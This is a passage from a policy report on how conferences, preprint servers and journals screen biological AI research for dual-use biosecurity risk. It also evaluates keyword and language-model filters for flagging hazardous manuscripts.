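None of these rules mentions pathogens, toxins or biosecurity. The closest reference is an article on the dual use of AI in drug discovery, in the reading list attached to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics.

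NeurIPS has the most detailed rules, set out in its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026). The conference tells authors to consider whether foreseeable misuse of their technology could injure or kill people, and it refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. It also says that authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse should control its use, for example by making users accept a code of conduct. Accepting a code of conduct is a much weaker condition than the checks on users in NTI's framework for managed access, because anyone can do it.

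Authors answer each question on the NeurIPS checklist with yes, no or "n/a" and can add a short justification. NeurIPS publishes the answers with the paper and rejects any submission without a checklist. One question covers possible harms, including malicious use. Researchers doing foundational work need not speculate about remote applications, but they should point out any "direct path" to a harmful one. Another question covers safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse.

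The checklist also allows researchers to withhold files. NeurIPS requires some reasonable way to reproduce a result, but not public code, and it accepts that some models may be available only to registered users. A group with a good security reason for restricting its weights should therefore find it easier to meet NeurIPS's requirements than those of a journal that requires open access to every model.

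ICML requires an impact statement in every paper, but authors can copy a sentence supplied by the conference if the societal consequences of their work are already well established. The sentence says there are many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This saves time for the many authors whose work raises no particular concern, but an author who has never thought about misuse can use the same sentence. ICML warns authors that ethics reviewers will see the statement if someone later flags the paper.

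In *Research Ethics*, ICML asks authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work. They need not deal comprehensively with general-purpose methods that others might apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". This exemption is sensible for a new training algorithm, but the developers of a general protein model could read it as permission to ignore misuse. The same page lists eight kinds of AI system banned in the European Union, such as systems that infer emotions at work, but gives no biological example.

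ICLR recommends an ethics statement only if authors think their paper raises ethical questions, but it requires all authors to confirm that they have read and will follow its Code of Ethics. In that code, ICLR says avoiding harm begins with consulting experts in the field where people will use the research. This would be useful advice for a machine learning group working on viruses, although the code does not mention biology and ICLR last reviewed it in August 2020.

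### From a reviewer's flag to a decision

An ethics review normally begins when an ordinary reviewer flags a paper. In 2025, NeurIPS told reviewers to flag "any questionable papers". On the 2026 form, they choose from eight areas of concern, and biological misuse would fall under "safety and security". A flag means that the concern, if correct, would justify rejecting the paper. ICML asks reviewers on its form what expertise an ethics reviewer would need. Biosecurity is not among the choices, but reviewers can select "other" and explain.

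Ethics reviewers then assess the concern and suggest ways to reduce the risk. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* told them to check whether the flagged concern was valid and whether the authors had done enough about it. Authors did not have to resolve the risk completely. Its examples of safety concerns were autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes.

Ethics reviewers send their advice to the paper's reviewers, its authors and the area chair, a researcher who oversees a group of papers. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers to review up to five papers each and set aside two weeks in July for the main round. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but program chairs can in rare cases. NeurIPS says that when this happened in the past, it gave the authors substantial guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

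Some papers with dual-use risks may never reach the ethics reviewers. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a paper does not need an ethics review when a problem is already clear, and one of its examples is a paper that "fails to discuss dual-use implications for their method". The reviewer should raise the problem with the area chair instead. The conference may then require the authors to add the discussion, or reject the paper and encourage them to submit it elsewhere.

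This is efficient if the paper's only problem is a missing paragraph. But someone has to judge whether the new paragraph is accurate, and the area chair may know no more about viruses than the authors do. If the paper is rejected, the authors could also submit it to another conference whose reviewers miss the problem.

NeurIPS and ICML tell reviewers to reward authors who are open about the possible harms of their work. The group in the example study therefore has less reason at these conferences than at bioRxiv to fear that an honest statement will count against it.

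### What becomes public after a refusal

ICLR publishes papers even if it rejects them, and authors who withdraw after the submission deadline cannot have their paper deleted. Under the normal rules, rejecting a paper therefore does not keep its contents private. The chairs might make an exception for a dangerous paper, but the author guidelines describe no procedure for doing so.

ICML began publishing the originally submitted version of each accepted paper in 2026, including supplementary material. If a reviewer persuades the authors to remove a sensitive table, readers could still find it in the submitted version unless the chairs intervene. The policy makes peer review more transparent but weakens one of the simplest ways to reduce misuse risk, removing sensitive details before publication.

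NeurIPS keeps rejected papers private unless the authors choose otherwise. But all three conferences let authors post their papers on arXiv before or during review, so a paper may have been public for months before it is rejected.

### How many papers conferences flag or refuse

Most of the published figures come from the early years of NeurIPS's ethics review. ACL, the main conference on language processing, provides a more recent comparison.

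| Conference | Papers flagged | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 of 9,122 | Eight accepted on conditions, one rejected |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 474 of 10,858 | Four recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 of 13,321 | Not reported |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | Four recommended for rejection |

The total for 2022 comes from NeurIPS (2023). Luccioni and colleagues reported 500 flagged papers for that year, so the counts are not exact. They also found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 papers flagged in the main track. The four most serious cases that year were all in a separate datasets and benchmarks track, whose own chairs made the final decision. In 2021, that track also rejected one paper partly on ethical grounds.

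According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), only 75 of the 391 flagged papers needed a full ethics review. Reviewers found major issues in 27 of them and recommended rejecting four more.

None of these reports identifies a biological paper among those flagged or rejected. Bengio and colleagues list the most common problems in 2021, including fake content, surveillance, withdrawn datasets and the treatment of people who label data, but they do not describe the subject of the one paper rejected from the main track. In 2023, reviewers flagged 76 main-track papers for "inappropriate potential applications and impact", a category that could include biological misuse, but NeurIPS does not break the figure down further.

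NeurIPS does not appear to have published similar counts for 2024 to 2026, and ICML and ICLR do not appear to publish any. Outsiders cannot easily produce their own counts, because NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers and lets authors decide whether to release their ethics reviews. Biological AI models have become much more common and capable since 2023, so the older figures are a poor guide to what reviewers see now.

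### How reliable the flags are

A 2021 experiment suggests that reviewers often don't flag the right papers, so a low number of flags is not very reassuring. Two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. Across the whole conference, 97% of flagged papers had a flag from just one reviewer.

The ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other. For 61% of papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer saw no ethical issue. In about two-fifths of those papers, the other reviewer did see one. Some of the original flags were mistakes, such as flags on papers whose results were badly presented.

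The NeurIPS chairs found some missed papers by searching submissions for known problems, including surveillance and withdrawn datasets. They did not report searching for biological risks, or list biosecurity among the areas of expertise of their 105 ethics reviewers, 92 of whom knew about discrimination and fairness. These figures are from 2021, and NeurIPS has since rewritten its guidance and its form. But biology is harder for most of its reviewers than the issues they disagreed about that year.

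### How arXiv moderates papers

arXiv relies on volunteer moderators, who mainly check that a submission is scholarly, interests researchers in the field and is in the right subject category. They do not peer review it. Smith and Sandbrink read arXiv's public explanation of moderation in 2022 and found no mention of dual use, safety or security. They thought this might be an important gap, because arXiv accepts papers in quantitative biology.

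arXiv may have changed its rules since then, and a moderator could always object to a paper that seemed dangerous. But a moderator who mainly checks the topic and quality of machine learning papers would have little reason to consider what a virologist might do with one. bioRxiv at least asks its volunteers whether a paper could harm the public.

As with bioRxiv, linked code and weights are outside arXiv's control, and a moderator can judge a paper's subject without opening the links.

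arXiv and the conferences could each assume that the other will catch a dangerous paper. A conference reviewer may think it pointless to object to something that is already public, while an arXiv moderator may leave difficult questions to peer review.

### Workshops on biology and biosecurity

Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single subject with their own organizers. A biology workshop may attract reviewers who understand both proteins and machine learning, so it could be better than the main conference at spotting a dangerous model. Workshop papers tend to be early versions of research that authors later submit elsewhere. NeurIPS allows authors to submit the same work to its main track if the workshop does not formally publish its papers.

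Biosecurity has become a subject for dedicated workshops. *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) announced a meeting in San Diego on December 6, 2025, where experts in AI, synthetic biology, policy and ethics would discuss how to build safeguards into generative tools. Most of these tools had none, according to the announcement. Machine learning researchers can learn about misuse at such a meeting, but it does not screen the thousands of papers in the main conference.

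The main conference's ethics review may not cover a workshop. In 2021, NeurIPS initially left its new datasets track out of ethics review because the track had a separate review process, and added it only after reviewing had begun. A workshop could easily be left out for the same reason. Its organizers could avoid this by asking authors about misuse and naming someone to handle concerns.

### Whether conferences should do more

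A group can describe a biological AI model on arXiv, release its weights and present it at a leading conference without anyone asking specifically about biological misuse. If the group has private money and its institution is outside the US federal rules, it may not have been asked earlier either. Conferences influence how a field behaves, so a clear rule at NeurIPS could reach many developers who never read a funder's policy. Luccioni and colleagues reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had cited the NeurIPS ethics review as a reason for starting their own.

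However, conference organizers have good reasons to be cautious about screening for biological risk. Most machine learning papers have nothing to do with biology, and most of those that do carry little risk. RAND rated fewer than a quarter of even the leading biological tools as high concern. If reviewers had flagged papers in 2025 at the 2023 main-track rate, ethics reviewers would have had about 690 papers to examine. Telling 20,000 reviewers to look for biological dangers as well could produce hundreds of false alarms and still miss the few papers that pose a serious risk.

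This is a strong argument against asking every reviewer to judge biosecurity, but a weaker one against asking authors a narrow question. Conferences could ask whether a model predicts or designs properties of pathogens or toxins, and send the paper to a specialist if the authors answer yes. Few authors would need to write more than "no". Specialists would at least see the papers whose authors recognized a possible risk. Conferences already match flagged papers to ethics reviewers by expertise, so they would mainly need to recruit reviewers who understand biology.

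Even then, a specialist's advice would come too late for weights that the authors had already released.

### What the example study would be asked

At NeurIPS, the group that ran the example study should answer yes to the questions about harms and safeguards, and point to its biosecurity statement. It can answer no to the question about open code and data, and explain that it offers managed access to the model. A reviewer might flag the paper under "safety and security" or decide that the statement already addresses the risk.

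ICML would require the group to write an impact statement, and the group should not use the stock sentence because its model has an obvious link to immune escape. ICLR's rules would let the group leave out an ethics statement, but the group's work seems to be what the conference means by potentially harmful insights.

For anonymous review, the group would have to leave the university's name and the contact address out of its biosecurity statement until the conference accepted the paper. It could still say that a university committee had examined the release plan.

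Authors should be careful about how they show reviewers material they plan to withhold. A file uploaded as supplementary material at ICML could become public if the conference accepts the paper. ICLR would also publish uploaded code, but it lets authors send reviewers and area chairs a private link during the discussion period. At NeurIPS, reviewers must keep submitted code and data confidential, though a model's weights might not fit within the 100-megabyte limit for supplementary files.

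The conference would probably accept or reject the paper on its technical merits. Unless someone flags the paper, the group's two advisers may be the only outsiders with relevant expertise who examine the model before publication.

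## How journals flag and review a manuscript

Journal editors can usually take longer over a paper than conference chairs can, and they can ask for changes before they accept it. In 2003, the editors of several leading journals agreed publicly that some papers should not be published, but not on how to recognize them, so each journal has had to work that out for itself.

### The editors' statement of 2003

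By early 2003, several published studies had worried scientists and politicians. In one, from 2001, Australian researchers reported a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. The anthrax letters later that year made people more anxious about what terrorists might learn from journals. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) urged the National Academy of Sciences to bring together publishers, scientists, security experts and officials, and the Academy held a one-day workshop on January 9, 2003. The next day, a group of editors, scientists and officials met separately to discuss what journals should do.

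The Journal Editors and Authors Group released its *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* in Denver in February 2003. Only about half of the 32 signatories were journal editors, although Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* calls them all editors. The other signatories included a White House science official and the director of the American Library Association's office for intellectual freedom. Gerald Fink also signed, a year before his committee published its report on dual-use research. So did Ariella Rosengard, whose research on the smallpox virus was among the studies that had caused concern.

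The signatories began by affirming a duty to publish research in enough detail for others to reproduce it, because nobody can build a strong biodefense on unverified findings. They promised to deal responsibly with papers that raise security issues and to get better at identifying them. They also accepted that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its potential benefit. In that case, "the paper should be modified, or not be published".

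The group did not define how much harm would be too much or who should decide. The *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* (2003) quoted a description of the process as "work in progress". A few months later, the microbiologist Stanley Falkow complained in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) that the statement lacked the guidelines editors needed.

This has changed little since. The National Academies found in 2017 that there were still no agreed guidelines on when to modify or refuse a paper. In August 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommended that publishers, funders and security agencies develop criteria for removing or delaying sensitive details.

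Journals in some fields, including microbiology, had already received many such papers and had devised their own procedures. The signatories suggested that other journals could start by using these as models.

### How the American Society for Microbiology reviews a paper

ASM publishes 16 journals, including the *Journal of Virology*. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how ASM's staff and editors check submitted manuscripts for dual-use risks.

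ASM asks authors to declare potential dual-use issues in their cover letter, so they have the first chance to raise a concern. A request like this can also trigger the disclosure rules in the 2026 US policy if the work is potential DGOF research.

Software then searches each manuscript for words and phrases of concern, including the names of agents on the federal Select Agents and Toxins List, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins whose possession the government regulates. ASM wants this stage to be "rapid and unobtrusive" (quoted in Greene and colleagues), so that most authors never notice it.

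People also check the manuscript against a set of questions. The American Society for Microbiology's *Editor Checklist*, last updated in July 2022, has eight on biosafety and biosecurity. Editors first consider whether the paper focuses on an agent on the federal list. They then consider whether the experiments in the paper:

- make a pathogen more virulent
- produce a pathogen that evades the immune response
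- produce resistance to a clinically useful drug
- make an agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- change which hosts or tissues an agent can infect
- recreate an eradicated or extinct agent or toxin
- make a population more susceptible to infection

If the software, a staff member, a peer reviewer or an editor flags the manuscript, the journal's editor-in-chief reviews it and may convene a committee. The committee makes the final decision on whether to publish the paper and what the authors must change. In 2023, its members included current and former members of the NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisory board.

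This procedure has a clear advantage over those at preprint servers and conferences because several people and a piece of software can each notice a problem. They can catch a risk that an author overlooks or prefers not to mention. The committee's members have also handled difficult cases before, unlike the editors at most other journals.

The procedure still relies heavily on lists. Greene and colleagues found that lists can let reviewers avoid thinking carefully about a risk. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) compare focusing on listed agents to searching under a lamppost, and point out that experts had barely anticipated the spread of Zika virus. Seven of ASM's questions partly solve this problem because they apply to any microbe. But all seven are about the results of experiments, so they fit computational studies badly.

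Code appears elsewhere on the checklist, under data availability. Editors check whether authors have said where readers can find any code or algorithms needed to replicate the study. The checklist has no question about whether anyone could misuse the code. An editor who follows it closely will therefore press for access to a biological AI model without being prompted to consider whether to limit that access.

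### Rules at Springer Nature, *Science* and *PNAS*

Other publishers use some of the same steps. *Editors Must Be Aware of Dual-Use Research*, a *Science Editor* article by Daniel Salsbury, then managing editor of *PNAS*, describes a meeting that the NSABB held with journal editors in January 2011. His account is old, and *PNAS* and *Science* may have changed their instructions since.

| Publisher or journal | What authors declare | Who advises the editors | Date of the account |
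|---|---|---|---|
| ASM | Any potential dual-use concern, in the cover letter | An internal committee and sometimes outside consultants | 2023 |
| *Science* | Whether their work could be DURC | Outside experts, usually volunteers | 2011 and 2023 |
| *PNAS* | Whether their work could be DURC | Security experts, in some cases | 2011 |
| Springer Nature | Whether DURC regulations apply to the study and, if so, who approved it | Experts, including peer reviewers who assess only the dual-use risk | Current policy, undated |

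At *Science*, editors assess a paper's scientific merit before its risk, according to Greene and colleagues. This saves time because they consult specialists only about papers they might publish. But if *Science* rejects a dangerous paper as uninteresting, its authors can submit it to another journal before anyone has considered how others could misuse it.

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, sets out its rules in *Dual Use Research of Concern*. The publisher tells authors to be aware of dual-use concerns, including nuclear and chemical ones, and to take steps to minimize misuse. It can also require a separate peer review of the dual-use risk, which is useful because ordinary reviewers may concentrate on whether the results are right.

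The publisher's disclosure rule is narrower. Authors should disclose whether their study is "subject to consideration" as DURC only "where relevant regulations exist". If the study is subject to consideration, they should name the authority that approved it and give a reference number. The request is almost the same as the one in the MDAR checklist and has the same weakness, because a group with a risky model may truthfully have no approval to report.

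Springer Nature does not mention AI models, weights or code in this policy, but its general test is broad enough to cover them because it applies to any "information that could be directly misapplied" to cause serious harm. An editor may not think to apply it to a file in a repository, though. Publishers seem to recognize the problem. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarizes a meeting with publishers and editors on September 30, 2025, which concluded that they needed stronger management of sensitive data and code, and more expertise in emerging fields.

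Springer Nature also reserves the right to correct, retract or remove a paper after publication. Only removal would do much to limit misuse, because corrections and retractions normally deal with errors, and a retracted paper often stays online with a notice. As with a preprint, removal would not delete copies already downloaded or stored elsewhere.

Under the publisher's written test, a paper's benefits must outweigh its risks, much as the signatories proposed in 2003. Editors might not apply such a test formally. Greene and colleagues studied eight organizations, including ASM and *Science*, and found that none routinely and explicitly weighed benefits against risks. Reviewers discussed the risks in small groups and looked for ways to reduce them. They did not use a common unit of risk or a standard form for detailed reviews.

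This is understandable, because nobody can reliably quantify either side, but it makes decisions hard to compare. Imperiale and Casadevall, who both served on the NSABB for nine years, think the board's definition of DURC works poorly in daily practice. An editor applying it must judge whether someone could "reasonably" anticipate a dangerous use, and they doubt that most editors and reviewers can judge this.

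### What an editor can decide

After the review, an editor can publish the paper unchanged, ask for more detail on safety, add an editorial, remove sensitive details or reject the paper. Editors can combine some of these. They can also delay a decision while they seek advice, as *PNAS* did in 2005 with the paper on the food supply.

Publishing the paper unchanged makes sense if the concern was a false alarm or the information is already widely available. Editors may also accept a real but small risk because other scientists need the result. Springer Nature expects risks to outweigh benefits "only very rarely" in papers that are otherwise good enough to publish.

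Editors who remain concerned have usually asked for more information about safety. Imperiale and Casadevall report that journals receiving papers on enhanced viruses almost always published them in full, but usually required the authors to say more about their biosafety and biosecurity methods. Readers can then see what precautions the laboratory took, and other groups can copy them. The added information does little to prevent misuse, because someone who wants to cause harm can ignore the precautions.

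Containment is irrelevant to a computational study. The nearest equivalent is a fuller biosecurity statement, which an editor could request with almost no loss to the paper's scientific value.

A journal can use an editorial to explain why it thought research was worth publishing. In 2005, *Science* received a paper on reconstructing the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The authors consulted several government health agencies, and the NSABB then reviewed the manuscript and approved publication but suggested changes to the text. According to the National Academies, *Science* published the paper with an editorial and without those changes.

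ASM has also published editorials alongside papers that raised concerns. These editorials can help readers understand a decision and hold the editors to account, but the paper still contains all the sensitive information, and an editorial may draw more attention to it.

Refusing a paper keeps it out of only one journal. The signatories of the 2003 statement noted that scientists also communicate through seminars, meetings and electronic posting. Imperiale and Casadevall add that some predatory journals will publish almost anything for a fee. An editor who refuses a paper because of its risks may therefore lose the chance to make it safer, since the authors might have accepted changes that the next editor won't ask for. When Gordon and colleagues described ASM's procedure, ASM had never refused a paper because of its risks.

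### Why removing details is hard

An editor can remove a few sensitive details instead of publishing everything or refusing the paper, but other scientists may need those details to check the work. The signatories of the 2003 statement promised both to publish enough for readers to reproduce a result and to modify dangerous papers, and an editor often cannot do both.

In 2011, *Science* and *Nature* each received a paper on genetic changes that allowed a dangerous bird flu virus to spread between mammals. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) first recommended leaving out the sequence details. In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at WHO's headquarters and called for full publication. The board then examined revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, and both papers appeared in full later that year.

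*One Study, Two Paths*, a 2012 article, reports that the board's members had come to think the work was less dangerous than it first seemed. Ken Berns, one of the members, also gave the practical reason that there was no good international mechanism for sending the missing details to people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on".

US policy made the compromise harder because unclassified basic research is open by default. In 1985, the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which the National Academies describe as the foundation of US policy on sharing scientific information. The directive bars the government from restricting the conduct or reporting of federally funded research unless it has classified the work or a statute allows the restriction.

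Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that officials could let the bird flu papers be published in full or classify them. Classification was impractical because the researchers had already done the work in unclassified laboratories, one of them in the Netherlands. In their view, journals could remove details only if the government invoked export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive goods and information abroad.

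NSDD-189 limits the government, so an editor and an author can still agree to leave something out of a paper. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* did this with the botulinum toxin sequence in 2013. The directive does prevent officials from simply ordering such a compromise, and it gives them no category between classified and unrestricted for the withheld material.

Export controls fill this gap badly. Lawyers who advised the National Academies explained that the main export rules for pathogens exempt published information, so researchers can often avoid the controls by making their results public. A cautious group that voluntarily limits sharing of its results may lose this exemption and face legal duties that it would have avoided by publishing everything. The controls also do not cover conversations between US citizens inside the United States, whatever the subject.

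Some scientists want a category between open and classified research. Imperiale and the microbiologist David Relman told the National Academies that a good deal of work belongs there. They noted that the Corson Report, whose recommendations led to NSDD-189, had already identified such a gray area and suggested that researchers might voluntarily withhold some of it. Imperiale argued that even slowing access temporarily could help. Other participants replied that governments should put more effort into regulation and technical defenses than into secrecy, particularly now that many countries fund and publish the same kinds of research.

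*Nature* decided in 2012 not to remove key findings from papers or share those findings only with selected readers. Philip Campbell, its editor at the time, later said that removing data or methods would prevent proper peer review and follow-up research. He also asked who would hold the removed information, who would choose the recipients, and how a university could keep it confidential. He worried that uncertainty about publication would discourage young scientists from entering the field.

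The botulinum case supports part of his argument, because other scientists could not check the finding while the sequence was secret. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, a 2018 analysis of the case, suggests that withholding the sequence may have increased the overall risk.

Campbell's practical questions are easier to answer for a biological AI model than for a virus sequence. A sequence is short, and no one can take it back once a recipient has read it. If a model is available only through an API with managed access, users never receive the weights, and the host can end their access later. Journals that refuse on principle to publish papers with details removed could accept this arrangement, because the article would still appear in full.

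Reproducibility would still suffer, however. NSDD-189 would not stop a group from choosing managed access, but a journal's own rules on sharing code might.

### The example study at an ASM journal

Suppose the group behind the example study submits its paper to an ASM journal. Under the same release plan as before, it withholds the weights, the training code and the ranking of unseen variants.

The group should say in its cover letter that someone could use its model to look for variants that escape antibodies. The 2026 US policy would not require more detail, because the work is not potential DGOF research, but a copy of the biosecurity statement would still help the editor.

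Whether the automatic search flags the agent depends mainly on which virus the group studied.

| Version of the study | Would a search for listed agents flag it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The virus is on the federal list | Yes | The name appears throughout the paper |
| The virus is common and not on the list | No | The search has no listed name to match |
| The model covers many viruses, and the paper names only broad families | Probably not | A listed virus may appear only in the training data |
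| A harmless study tests stored blood samples for antibodies to a listed virus | Yes | The software matches the name, whatever the purpose |

The list is a poor guide to the risk in these cases. A model for an unlisted virus that spreads easily could be more worrying than a routine study of a listed one. ASM also searches for phrases, so the group's own sentence about escaping antibodies might lead to a flag. That flag would result from the group's candor, however, and not from any examination of the model.

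An editor would then work through the eight questions. The answer about listed agents would again depend on the virus. Of the other seven, the closest to applying is whether the experiments produce a pathogen that evades the immune response. The literal answer is no, because the group did no experiments. An editor who considers the question's purpose would probably still refer the paper upward, because the model predicts the changes that could lead to such a pathogen.

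The data availability questions might instead lead the editor to ask for more disclosure. The group has withheld training code that a reader would need to replicate the study in full. Its data availability statement should explain why, and how researchers can use the model online and apply for the weights. Otherwise, one editor might ask for the files while a colleague considers whether they are safe to release.

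If the paper reaches the editor-in-chief because of the cover letter or a flag, the committee could ask about matters the questions don't cover, such as how the model performs on related viruses, who will approve applications for the weights, and whether the published measurements would let an outsider train a similar model. Members who know pathogen research well might need a machine learning specialist's help with the last point.

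The committee would probably let the journal publish the paper, perhaps with an editorial, because the group has already removed the most sensitive results and the work clearly benefits vaccine designers. The committee might ask for one more change, such as a firm date for reviewing access to the weights. If the group had printed its full ranking of unseen variants, the committee would have to decide whether readers needed it to judge the model, or whether showing it to the peer reviewers in confidence would be enough.

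## Sorting manuscripts with keyword filters and language models

At most checkpoints, a risky paper gets a closer look only if a person notices it. Software can scan every submission, and researchers have begun to test whether language models could pick out the few that need dual-use review. ASM already searches manuscripts for words of concern. A language model can try to distinguish a study that makes a pathogen more dangerous from one on treating the disease it causes, which a word search can't do.

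### How a two-stage filter works

In the first stage, software keeps every paper that contains a word on a list and drops the rest. In the second, a language model or a smaller trained classifier scores the remaining papers. The list has to be broad because a dropped paper never reaches the second stage. Scoring should then remove most of the false alarms.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter like this to keep hazardous biology out of an AI model's training data. In tests, their word list alone caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. In one part of the training data, the list alone would have removed 9.4% of documents, and the second stage reduced that to 5.0%. An AI developer loses little by discarding a harmless web page, but a false alarm about a manuscript takes up a reviewer's time and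 may delay the paper.

Sharma and colleagues used the same design on preprints. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025, and word matching kept 2,361 (4.5%). GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria concern DURC and three concern PEPPs. The researchers devised the other five, which they call governance criteria, to identify technical details that could make misuse easier.

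GPT-4.1 scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time to avoid order bias. The researchers averaged the three scores for each criterion and flagged the 232 papers (23.2%) that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

### The control samples

To check that the scores reflected the papers' content, Sharma and colleagues also scored 500 random bioRxiv papers that the word filter had dropped and 500 random papers from arXiv. Across all the criteria, the bioRxiv papers averaged 0.020 and the arXiv papers 0.001, compared with 1.16 for the 1,000 papers that had passed the filter.

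This was an easy test, because most of the control papers had nothing to do with dangerous pathogens and giving them low scores took little judgment. Harmless papers about the same pathogens, such as vaccine trials or hospital surveys, would have made a more useful control. The researchers also showed that the scores differed from random numbers between 0 and 5, as would be expected of any language model.

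The low scores of the dropped bioRxiv papers suggest that the word filter misses little, but the sample included only 500 of the roughly 50,000 papers it dropped. Even if none of those 500 raised a real concern, up to about 0.6% of all the dropped papers, or around 300, could.

The scores also depend heavily on the model. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same 1,000 papers an average of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many papers the second model would have flagged. GPT-4.1's average seems high, because a chart in the paper shows only a small share of papers scoring 1 or more on any one criterion. The average may exclude scores of zero.

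### Krippendorff's alpha

The researchers measured how consistently each model scored the same paper with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the three runs always agree, 0 if they disagree as much as chance would predict, and 0.75 if they disagree a quarter as much as that. The version used here treats a 0 and a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 2 and a 3. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the measure, recommends at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones.

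With GPT-4.1, no criterion reached 0.80; the highest was 0.797. Eight of the 17 reached 0.67, if one at 0.668 is rounded up. The lowest, a governance criterion, was 0.33. With the second model, only five of the individual values reached 0.67, although the paper's summary gives the number as ten.

The paper's figure and table also label the criteria differently. The figure lists the sixth DURC criterion as which tissues a pathogen infects, while the table lists it as immune evasion, with an alpha of 0.758. A reader therefore can't tell how consistently GPT-4.1 judged immune evasion, the main concern in the example study.

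Even a high alpha would not show that the scores were right, since a model that misreads an abstract the same way three times gets a perfect alpha. *Identifying Evidence-Based Nudges in Biomedical Literature with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model classified each of 197 articles seven times and the majority answer was used. Every article selected this way was relevant, but the model found only 12% of the relevant ones.

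Measuring accuracy requires comparing the scores with expert judgments, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge they have not done on a large scale. A modest sample would have helped. For *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026), annotators read a sample of abstracts without seeing a model's labels, and agreed with 95% of its biology labels.

Experts would find it harder to label a paper's dual-use risk than its subject. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, whether each of 22 virus studies met the US criteria for dangerous research. The specialists disagreed on seven.

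### Why a flag on an abstract is not a finding of danger

Sharma and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to count indirect evidence, such as an experimental design that implies a concern, as well as results stated in the abstract. A paper can therefore score 3 without reporting any dangerous result. One PEPP criterion requires only that the pathogen could plausibly spread widely among people, so the model might flag a study of how to treat a natural virus, even though such a virus is not a PEPP.

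The researchers give the example of a study of a bat coronavirus's potential to spill over into people. Their filter flagged it on three criteria, although it addresses a legitimate public health question. They stress that they do not consider the flagged papers dangerous or their authors negligent. It is also hard to tell from an abstract whether a reader could repeat the work, or what equipment and skills that would take.

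Godbold and colleagues show that a paper's vocabulary can be a poor guide to its risk. They found 20,099 abstracts containing the phrase "gain of function". Almost three-quarters were about human genes, in fields such as cancer research, and only 15 papers (about one in 1,340) described experiments that met the criteria. Word matching also missed relevant work. Of 62 papers in which a gene from one microbe gave another a new disease-related function, only 12 used the phrase in the title or abstract.

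### How much work the flags would create

If the 23.2% rate held for all 2,361 papers that passed the word filter, about 548 would be flagged over two years, or about 23 a month. A stricter rule would flag far fewer.

| Rule for flagging a paper | Papers among the 1,000 | Estimate for two years | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 17 criteria | 232 | 548 | 23 |
| At least one DURC criterion | 114 | 269 | 11 |
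| At least one DURC and one PEPP criterion | 56 | 132 | 5 or 6 |
| At least one criterion of each of the three kinds | 13 | 31 | 1 |

Twenty-three papers a month is about one every working day. If each took a specialist two hours, reviewing them would take 46 hours a month, a little more than a week's work. If each took a full day, reviewing them would be a full-time job. A large preprint server could probably pay for either, but it would need someone available almost every day to keep to bioRxiv's usual screening time of 24 to 48 hours.

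These estimates are rough. The 1,000 papers were the most recent, not a random sample, and a server that switched models could get a very different number of flags. The stricter rules would also miss a paper that raises a single serious concern.

### Why most flags would be false

Even a fairly accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when real hazards are rare. Suppose a server receives 10,000 papers, specialists reviewing them all would find 10 that needed some intervention, and the filter catches nine of those 10. The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate could well be lower.

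| Harmless papers flagged by mistake | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,997 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

The 90% detection rate and the first row roughly match the results of an early classifier from Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Illinois. Ting, Caswell and colleagues trained it on 272 expert-labeled abstracts (*Automated Recognition of Dual Use Publications*, 2019). Their best methods found about 90% of the papers with at least potential DURC, with a false-positive rate below 30%. They also found that ordinary words around the expert's keywords were critical to the result, which is a good reason to add a second stage that uses the whole abstract.

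A second stage reduces false flags but misses some of the hazards the first stage caught. In the first row, if the second stage caught 90% of the real hazards and wrongly kept 10% of the harmless papers, the false flags would fall from 2,997 to about 300. The two stages together would catch only about eight of the 10 hazards, assuming their mistakes were unrelated.

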